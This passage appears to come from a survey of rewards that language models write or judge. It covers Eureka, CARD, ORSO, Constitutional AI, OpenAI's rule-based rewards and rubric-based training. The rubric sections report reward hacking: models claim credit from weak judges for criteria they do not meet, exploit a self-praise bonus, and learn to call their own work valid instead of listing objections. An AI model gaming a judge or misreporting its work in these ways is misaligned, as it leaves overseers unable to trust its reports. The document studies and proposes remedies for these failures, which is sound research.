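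On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained on these rewards learned about as well as agents trained on expert-written ones, or better. The researchers had tuned the training settings for the experts' rewards, so the comparison slightly favoured the experts. The researchers also tested six movements that had no expert reward, such as a back flip by a one-legged robot. Judging from video, they found that agents succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts.

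A user can also correct the reward without reading the code. After each training run, the user watches a video of the agent and comments on it, and GPT-4 revises the program. The instruction "control the Ant to lie down", for a four-legged robot, did not specify which way up the robot should be, so the user asked for the opposite orientation and the next agent learned it. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 started with an expert's program for a similar task as an example. Without the example, the first program was worse and the comments helped less. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, and every round required another training run.

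### Eureka: searching for a better program

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates the revision of reward code. GPT-4 receives the instruction and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. It writes 16 candidate reward functions, and a separate agent trains on each function that runs. The agents are then scored on a success measure written by a person. In the next round, GPT-4 receives the best-scoring function and a summary of its training, and writes 16 revisions. A search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

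The summary lists the value of every term in the reward at regular intervals during training. In one search for a reward to make a humanoid robot run, a term had stayed at zero throughout, so GPT-4 removed it and added one for upright posture. The new term then stayed between 3.02 and 3.33. GPT-4 concluded that training was hardly affecting it and rescaled it. When the summaries contained only the success score, results on nine of the tasks fell by an average of 28.6%.

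Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot and compared its rewards with those supplied by the tasks' designers. Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the designers' on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 two-handed tasks in another. The researchers write that Eureka "outperforms" human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure seems to include ties, because it matches the combined 24 of 29. The average improvement was 52%, after the researchers capped the scores for a few tasks on which Eureka did far better.

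Eureka can also start from an expert's reward function. In a task where two hands hold a kettle and a bucket, Eureka's revision raised success from 11% to 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

### A penalty that fades

One of Eureka's tasks was "to make the shadow hand spin the object to a target orientation". The shadow hand is a simulated robot hand with five fingers. GPT-4's first program rewarded only the match between the object's orientation and the target. In the second round, GPT-4 added a penalty for spinning too fast. With simpler names, the program was:

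```python
def reward(object_rotation, target_rotation, object_spin):
    error = abs(dot(object_rotation, target_rotation) - 1) / 2
    match = exp(-20 * error)
    speed = length(object_spin)
    if speed > 5:
        penalty = exp(-10 * (speed - 5))
    else:
        penalty = 0
    return match - penalty
```

The penalty shrinks as speed rises above 5, when it should grow. It is almost 1 just above 5, about 0.37 at 5.1, about 0.007 at 5.5, and practically zero at 6. An agent therefore loses nearly all its reward for spinning the object slightly too fast, but almost nothing for spinning it much too fast. Using 1 − exp(−10 × (speed − 5)) instead would have made the penalty increase with speed.

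The success score rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after this revision. The score counts how many target orientations the hand reaches in a row, so it does not measure whether the spinning is steady. The increase may also be luck, because each candidate gets only one training run. A programmer could find the mistake by reading the code, but Eureka chooses programs by their scores alone. The program that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate Eureka's revisions contains a penalty with the same flaw.

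### The cost of training runs

If a model writes K candidates in each of N rounds, and each candidate needs its own training run, the search takes

K × N training runs.

Suppose an engineer wants a reward for the cup task and tests eight candidates in each of five rounds, with a million steps per training run. The search needs 40 queries, while a judge model that scores every step would need a million for a single run. But the search also needs 40 training runs, or 40 million steps. If each run takes 15 minutes in a fast simulator, the search takes ten hours on one processor. Eight processors running in parallel could finish it in 75 minutes, but would use the same ten processor-hours. A real robot that takes ten steps a second would need about 28 hours for one run and 46 days for all 40.

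Eureka's searches were larger. One search tests up to 16 candidates in each of five rounds, so it takes up to 80 training runs, and five searches take up to 400. Each search took less than a day on eight processors, or less than 192 processor-hours. At the GPT-4 prices quoted by Su and colleagues, 80 queries would cost $0.80 to $8, while 192 processor-hours would cost $192 even at $1 per hour.

The later rounds may not be worth running. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found diminishing returns from further rounds, probably because most reward programs are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the weights. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly criticises Eureka for redundant rounds. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to writing one reward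 for a whole task, and proposes splitting the task into short, simple subtasks.

### Cheaper searches

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, which can reject a bad reward function without training an agent on it. CARD trains an agent on the first reward program and records the agent's successful and failed attempts. It then scores these recordings with each revised program. A good reward function should give successful attempts a higher average reward per step than failed ones. If a revised program does so in fewer than 80% of cases, CARD skips the training run and prompts the language model for another revision.

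Suppose a revised program for the cup task gives 1 point for each step on which the robot holds the cup and 5 points for delivering it. In a failed recording, the robot holds the cup for 27 of 30 steps, an average of 0.9 points per step. In a successful 20-step recording, the robot holds the cup for 10 steps and delivers it, earning 15 points, or 0.75 per step. Because the program scores the failure higher, CARD can reject the program in a fraction of a second.

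CARD used three queries per task, compared with 96 for Eureka in the same experiments, and about 14,000 tokens (pieces of words that a model reads or writes) instead of 663,000. On 12 simulated tasks, its rewards worked about as well as Eureka's or better, and they matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten. On two tasks, a third round of revision lowered performance considerably. The check also requires the first agent to succeed at least occasionally, because it compares successes with failures.

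*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) still compares several candidate reward functions but does not give each one a full training run. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep playing. ORSO starts a separate agent for each candidate and trains one agent at a time, for 1% of a normal run. It then measures how well that agent does the task and selects which agent to train next. With computing time for five full runs, an ordinary search could fully train only five of 16 candidates. ORSO can divide the same time into 500 short periods and use most of them on the promising candidates.

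Committing to one reward too early is risky because a reward that speeds early progress may stop helping later. ORSO's best selection rule estimates each agent's total shortfall from the best possible performance, and trains a poor candidate only until its shortfall matches the leader's. Across six simulated tasks, ORSO achieved 56% more task reward than full training runs with the largest computing budget. It also matched expert-written rewards in about the same time as an ordinary search that used up to eight times as many processors. Even simple selection rules brought most of the benefit, so an ordinary search spends much of its computing time on candidates that are plainly failing.

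*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces training runs with a language model that revises the robot's control program after each trial. This is much faster but gives worse results on tasks that benefit from long training.

The table compares these methods. The figures for Text2Reward leave out human feedback, and those for Eureka are for one search.

| Method | Queries per task | Training runs per task | What people provide besides the instruction |
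|---|---|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 2 | None; uses a planner | Templates and reward terms for each robot |
| Text2Reward | 1 | 1 | Description of the environment |
| Eureka | 80 | Up to 80 | Simulator code and a success measure |
| CARD | 3 | 1 to 3 | Description of the environment and a test for success |
| ORSO | 4 to 16 per set of candidates | Computing time of 5 to 15 full runs | Simulator code and a task reward |

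### How far "human-level" goes

The "human-level reward design" in Eureka's subtitle depends on a hand-written success measure, which a user with only a sentence would not have. Eureka searches for the reward program whose trained agent scores highest on that measure. For opening a cabinet, the measure is 1 if the door has moved more than 0.39 units and 0 otherwise. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka therefore cannot determine on its own what good performance is. On tasks like this one, Eureka converts an existing sparse reward into a dense one, which is useful but easier than working out what a speaker wants.

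The success measure also affects the comparison with experts, because Ma and colleagues used it both to pick the best of up to 400 candidates per task and to compare that winner with a single expert program. Human designers can also fit a reward too closely to one measure, but they rarely try 400 versions. Ma and colleagues reduced the role of luck by training five new agents on each winning reward, and they used training settings tuned for the experts' rewards.

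In some tasks, the instruction seems to contradict the success measure. One two-handed task tells the hands to close an open door, but counts success when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which presumably means that the door is open. Two other door tasks have the reverse problem. A reward program that followed these instructions would score badly, and the search would discard it. Good results on such tasks therefore show that Eureka can maximise the success measure, but not that it understood the instruction.

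Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a success measure may not match what people want, or may not exist. In one experiment, they replaced it with written comments. The instruction was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the first agent moved forward in squat jumps. After a comment about this, the second waddled like a duck, and the third hopped on one foot. A large majority of 20 students preferred the agent eventually trained with comments to the one from Eureka's normal search, although it ran slightly slower. Zhang and colleagues call the need for a task reward a key limitation of ORSO, especially for qualities such as a "nice" way of walking. They suggest that vision-language models or human preferences could replace the task reward.

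### Access to the state

Reward code also needs variables. Engineers no longer have to write a predicate for every kind of goal, as they did for Cleanup World, but the simulator must still provide the cup's position. Ma and colleagues reply that simulators can easily provide such variables, through either their source code or a separate interface. They also tested Eureka on a humanoid simulator that supplies its observations as one list of 376 numbers, with comments explaining what the numbers mean. The humanoid ran at a speed of 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one.

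This answers the objection for training in simulation. A real robot can run a trained policy without computing the reward. Xie and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up and stack cubes, then transferred the policies to a real arm. A depth camera and an image-segmentation model estimated the cubes' positions, which the policies needed as input.

*DrEureka* (2024) also uses the language model to prepare for differences between the simulator and the real world. The model writes the reward and chooses how much to vary the simulator's physical properties during training, so that the policy does not depend on one exact value. The researchers compared the results on real robots with two existing human designs. They then tried to make a four-legged robot balance and walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human design existed.

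Learning directly on a real robot is harder because sensors have to supply every quantity in the reward. The reward program may also omit quantities that the simulator reports. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot learned to scratch a person's itch and scored well on the task's official reward, but at one point it pressed on the person's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

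### Benchmarks in the training data

A language model may have seen a benchmark's official rewards during training. Ma and colleagues reply that both of their benchmarks were released around or after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off in September 2021, so the model was unlikely to have seen much about them. They also checked whether Eureka's rewards were disguised copies of the experts'. On the nine tasks in the first benchmark, they computed both rewards for every step of training and measured the correlation. Most correlations were weak, some were negative, and they were lower on harder tasks. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet had a correlation of −0.30 with the expert's reward and worked much better than it.

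The low correlations are good evidence against copying, but GPT-4's training data could still have included a lot about these kinds of task, because researchers had studied running humanoids and poles balanced on carts for years before 2021. The argument about dates is also much weaker for newer models, because Eureka's prompts and rewards are now public, as are many papers that use the same benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* withholds the official reward from the prompt, but the model could still have learned it during training.

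### Results from 2026

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods with the same number of training runs each. REvolve, which keeps a population of candidates instead of only the best, performed best overall, and the differences among the others were mostly unclear. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices, of which only four clearly helped. Two of these were keeping the version of the agent that earned the most reward during training, instead of the last version, and summarising the feedback given to the language model. The reported gains from many of the more complicated ideas in this field may therefore depend on particular tasks or settings.

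One of the six methods works without a hand-written success measure. In *RDA* (2026), a vision-language model watches the trained agent, judges which parts of the task it completed and diagnoses what went wrong. Its assessments were less reliable on the humanoid and care tasks than on simpler ones. A camera can show whether a robot has pressed a button, but not how hard it is pressing on someone's arm. Human ratings from video had the same weakness. When two of the researchers judged whether agents had completed their tasks, the correlation with the official scores was 0.78 for simple robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 for the care tasks and 0.26 for the humanoid.

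The researchers then improved RDA with five simple changes, including giving the vision-language model numerical information about the state. The new method, ERA-U, ranked second overall across 21 tasks, behind ERA-S, which is identical except that it uses the official reward to choose among candidates. ERA-U's result is encouraging for users who have no success measure, although the researchers had used official scores on four of the tasks to choose the changes. The ranking stayed the same when those tasks were excluded. Neither method consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the humanoid and care tasks.

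*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines why language models' first attempts at reward code go wrong. The experiments mainly used grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The most common faults were rewarding the same progress repeatedly and misinterpreting the environment's variables. Faulty reward code can lower performance. In one grid with lava, agents trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's first program succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for agents with only the sparse reward, although results varied widely between runs.

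The method trains an agent briefly, checks for signs of these faults and prompts the model to fix them. For example, if an agent collects a lot of reward but rarely finishes the task, the method warns the model that the reward may encourage the wrong behavior. With up to three such revisions, success on a key-and-door task reached 97.6%, compared with 2.3% for the sparse reward alone. On another task, success rose from 31.2% with the first reward program to 86.7%. On the key-and-door task, success varied far more between programs written from the same prompt than between repeated training runs with one program, so trying several programs is more useful there than retraining with the same one.

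Much of the improvement from revising reward programs came from telling the model about common mistakes, not from the results of the short training run. Wang and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on two tasks. Before each model wrote its first program, they gave it a full description of the environment's variables and a list of faults to avoid. Revision then helped in only some cases, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With only ten runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

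Writing four programs at the start and choosing the best also worked about as well as revising one. In 2023, however, Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 candidates from GPT-4 did better than 32 first attempts. The tasks were very different, so the difference may not be due to newer models. Still, for simple tasks with well-described variables, a careful prompt and a few candidates may now be enough, with far fewer training runs than Eureka's 400.

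## 2022–2026: written principles and rubrics as rewards for language models

Reward code depends on numbers that a simulator can supply, such as the position of a cup. When the agent is itself a language model, its action is a written answer, and no simulator can measure whether an answer is kind or medically sound. Developers therefore write such requirements as principles or lists of criteria, and another language model judges each answer against them, much as GPT-3 judged negotiations for Kwon and colleagues.

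By 2022, developers typically trained the reward models for chat assistants on tens of thousands of human comparisons, using the approach of Christiano and colleagues. Written principles can replace many of these human comparisons.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human comparisons of harmfulness with comparisons by a language model acting as judge. They wrote 16 principles for the judge, one of which is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. For each comparison, the judge receives a randomly chosen principle, a conversation and two possible answers, labeled A and B. A reward model learns from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters.

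Suppose the judge gives A an 80% probability of being better than B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting reward for A is higher than B's by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the program recorded only that A had won, training would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the probabilities than with wins alone. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, so they limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the fitted difference in reward at about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme answers.

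In the first stage, an assistant criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to written principles, and the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. This gave the second stage, reinforcement learning, a better starting point.

The judge made all 182,831 comparisons of harmfulness. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the method replaced human labels only for harmfulness.

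Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human comparisons of both qualities, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the test favoured the new method, because the workers had instructions to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal. The older assistant had learned from comparisons made in an earlier period, when workers often rewarded evasion.

With too much training, the new assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to hostile questions. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. If the labels had come from people, a change like this would have required them to make new comparisons.

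### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Under a principle of choosing the less harmful answer, the judge must decide what counts as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to enforce a much more detailed policy, which included refusing certain requests with a short apology and no lecture. Human annotators had filled gaps in the instructions with their own assumptions. For example, some preferred answers that gave people at risk of self-harm a US hotline number, which would not help people in other countries.

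The researchers divided the policy into propositions, short statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "contains a short apology". Language models judged these more accurately than they could rate an answer against the whole policy. Let φᵢ be the judge's probability that proposition i is true, and wᵢ its weight. The reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N,

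where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons of helpfulness. The researchers also used a few broader features, such as the probability that an answer is ideal, which they calculated from the propositions.

Suppose a user asks for malware. The weights are 1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for supplying the malware.

| Answer | R_helpful | Refuses | Judgmental | Supplies malware | R_total |
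|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.20 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.15 |
| Working malware | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.50 |

Helpfulness alone would put the malware first, but the total puts it last. To find the weights, a program takes pairs of answers in which the policy ranks a above b and minimises

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)).

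This loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the other, as it does for every pair in the table. If the weight for judgmental language were only −0.5, the judgmental refusal would score 0.75, which is 0.45 below the polite one. Reducing the resulting loss of 0.55 would make the weight more negative.

A language model wrote the good and bad answers for this step, so nobody had to rank them. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop because there were only about 20 weights for each type of response. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand and used them to improve the judge's prompts. They also needed a capable judge. The largest model judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 74.8% for a model trained with about 0.5% as much computing power.

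In a human evaluation, the model trained with these rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and unnecessary refusals 97.0% of the time. The figures were 100% and 84.7% for a model trained on human safety comparisons, and 93.6% and 98.1% for one trained only to be helpful. The rules gave the best balance, but the model trained on human comparisons was the safest, so a developer who worries more about unsafe answers than about refusals might prefer that approach.

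The human-labelled data also had too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the safe requests came with one, and the first model trained on this data refused every safe request in the test. The researchers had to add refusals to the data by hand before they could make the comparison. The rules avoid this problem because they lower the reward whenever the model refuses unnecessarily.

Using the judge's probabilities also distinguishes answers more finely than asking it for a score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B, asked for a number between 0 and 1, mostly gave 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers switched to the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".

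Mu and colleagues expect rules to be less useful for subjective tasks, such as writing an essay, where it is hard to say exactly what makes an answer good.

### A rubric for each question

A safety policy can apply the same propositions to thousands of requests, but a good answer to a medical question depends on the question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics had an average of 7.5 criteria. If cⱼ is 1 when an answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

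r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake has a weight of 0.9.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3.

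An answer that applies the formula correctly but then recommends all 780 units meets the criteria for the formula and for using the patient's data, which are worth 1.7 together. Another criterion, worth 0.7, requires both the steps of the calculation and a mention of the reduced dose. A strict judge gives no credit for meeting half of this criterion, so the reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. A lenient judge gives full credit, which raises the reward to 0.45. The prompt for writing rubrics describes an answer that misses an essential criterion as invalid, but under this formula a dangerous answer still receives part of the reward.

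A second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, worked best overall. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
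| A model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics did as well as the doctors' own and could replace them. But the model-written rubrics depended on expert knowledge in the reference answers, and without it they did no better than a judge that compared each answer with a reference.

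In a further test, leaving out the criteria about common mistakes made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes another model will make.

In the main experiment, rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to a judge given only the question and answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so some of this gain may come from fitting to that judge's scoring. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was 7%.

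Rubrics can also help when a program can check the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### Checklists against ordinary reward models

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared rubrics with reward models trained on preferences, which Gunjal and colleagues did not do. They used ordinary requests to a chatbot. For each of 130,000 requests, a language model read several answers of different quality and wrote yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. A judge then scored two new answers on each question from 0 to 100. If a program could check a requirement exactly, such as the number of commas, its result counted too. The researchers treated the answer with the higher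 weighted average as the better one and trained the chatbot on these pairs.

The table compares chatbots all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork and ArmoRM are ordinary reward models. The first three tests measure how well a chatbot follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general helpfulness, with scores corrected for style or length.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
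|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved all five scores, and they worked best for detailed instructions. Skywork was better for general helpfulness, so the paper's title is an overstatement. Using the judge without a checklist lowered four of the five scores, so the gains came from the checklists rather than from the judge's general ability.

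In early trials, the chatbot sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues fixed this by adding to every checklist a requirement that the response answer the request directly, without irrelevant material and in a suitable tone. They note that an earlier reward model that took written instructions had a similar problem, and that its developers also added fixed instructions.

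A judge model that takes its criteria as input can apply a new principle immediately, unlike the reward model in Constitutional AI. Two reward models from 2025 also use written principles. RewardAnything takes the principle as part of its input, and DeepSeek-GRM generates its own for each question before scoring the answers.

### The cost of judging every answer

Viswanathan and colleagues trained each chatbot in about 3 hours on eight processors, but judging the answers against the checklists took 92 hours on the same hardware. That is 736 processor-hours, or about $7,400 at the $10 per processor-hour that Leng and colleagues assumed for FLORA. Much of the judging time went to collecting 25 scores per requirement, which were then averaged. Using five scores cut the time to 40 hours, and using three cut it to 32. Results were similar on IFEval and InFoBench, but gains on FollowBench were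 less consistent.

These researchers judged only two answers per request, and they did so before training. Many newer methods judge answers throughout training with an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and trained for 300 steps with a batch size of 96. The judge scored 28,800 answers if the batch size refers to answers, or 460,800 if it refers to questions. Judging an average of 7.5 criteria per answer separately would take between 216,000 and 3.5 million queries, while judging the whole rubric at once takes only one query per answer.

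Training agents that act in many steps takes even more judgements. In *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents learning to operate a computer made eight attempts at each of 12 tasks before every update, with up to 30 steps per attempt. A judge assessed each step three times, for up to 8,640 judgements per update.

### How models exploit a weak judge

Costs like these encourage developers to use cheap judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the judges' verdicts. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

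Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model's reward kept rising, but most of the new reward was for criteria it had not met. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

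Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of these mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion the answer only partly met, like the dosage criterion above. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or never mentioned, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

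The researchers also found a warning sign that requires no judge. They had the model answer questions with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those same answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

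Judges can also prefer a certain style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or praise for itself. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps. It did so sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature.

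The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. The model's HealthBench score was 42.8 before training and rose to 47.4 with the unbiased judge, but fell to 36.1 with the bonus. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. Some of the affected models lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, perhaps because its judge also favors the same features. The researchers deliberately made the bonus large, so these figures don't measure how much harm a bias usually does.

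Rewards from a judge can also make a model less honest. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), a model had to link two words through common phrases and then list possible objections to each link. The judge read the objections along with the answer, so criticising its own work could lower the model's score. The model learned to call its links valid instead.

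### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A stronger judge cannot correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete by 1.07 points, but less accurate by 0.85, less relevant by 1.10 and less concise by 2.91.

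The rubrics probably caused much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% was for checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly. Answers became much longer and included more false claims.

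The evidence casts doubt on gains measured with rubrics, including those on HealthBench, where criteria that reward including something also make up 76.1% of the weight. It is not conclusive, because the panel consists of language models, which may share biases, and the researchers trained only one model in each setting.

Training with written criteria does not always make answers worse. In *COGTRL*, Kumbhar, Mashetty and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write research plans, using o3-mini to score the plans for qualities such as plausibility and feasibility. They told o3-mini not to reward wordiness or unsupported claims. In a blind test, experts preferred the resulting plans to those of other models 71% of the time.

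Researchers have proposed several remedies. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that explicit scoring guidelines brought a judge's scores significantly closer to human ones. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying the same criteria each time. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best, and dropping similar criteria together helped further. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

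Researchers can also look for exploits before training a model on the reward. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions to earn more reward, without changing that second model. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model being improved as this method did. Rewritten instructions that led to reward hacking often described the trick in plain words. Deleting those passages reduced the hacking and kept much of the legitimate improvement. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers had asked for hacking strategies and specified which trick to delete.

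## What a reward taken from language leaves unspecified

What a person wants has to be put into words, the words turned into a reward function, and the reward function used to train an agent. Part of what the person wants can be lost at each step. The medical rubrics that gave little weight to accuracy are an example of loss at the first step, since nobody wants a longer answer with more false claims in it. Better wording can reduce that loss, but it does not help if no reward function can express what the words say, or if an agent trained on a faultless reward learns to pursue something else.

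### From wish to words

Someone who asks a robot to put coffee on the desk during a video call will not usually tell it to keep clear of the laptop. Shipps (2026) uses this example in *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* to show how much a short request leaves unstated. A robot that treats the request as a complete description of the task has no reason to avoid the laptop.

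*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on ground with no lava, so it does not occur to her to penalise lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward literally, it drives in. A reward that did penalise lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot cannot infer from its absence whether she minds lava.

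To turn this into mathematics, let w be the reward Alice really wants, w̃ the one she wrote, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she likes in that environment:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β × G),

where G is the average return, measured by w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and a larger β means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible wish:

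P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) P(w).

Suppose the robot in Alice's test garden can reach the target along a dirt path, for a return of 7, or by a short cut over the grass. The short cut is worth 9 if she doesn't mind about the grass and 5 if she does. She can write a reward with a grass penalty, which sends the robot along the path, or one without, which sends it over the grass. She includes the penalty. With β = 1, the probability that she would do so is

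e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁵) ≈ 0.88 if she minds about the grass, and
e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁹) ≈ 0.12 if she doesn't.

A robot that began with even odds is now 88% sure that she minds. The garden had no lava, so both figures would be the same whatever she thought about lava, and the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

In a new garden, the robot's short route crosses lava. That route returns 9 if lava is harmless and −11 if it is not, while a detour returns 7. If the robot assigns a 50% probability to harm, the short route returns −1 on average and the robot takes the detour. If it assigns only 5%, the average is 8 and the robot crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, not the average, so it takes the detour in both cases.

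In simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to work from the classifier's labels.

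A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one, and each step of the inference requires solving a planning problem. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to a designer who writes a separate reward for each test environment. The robot combines these rewards, treating each as independent evidence about one true reward.

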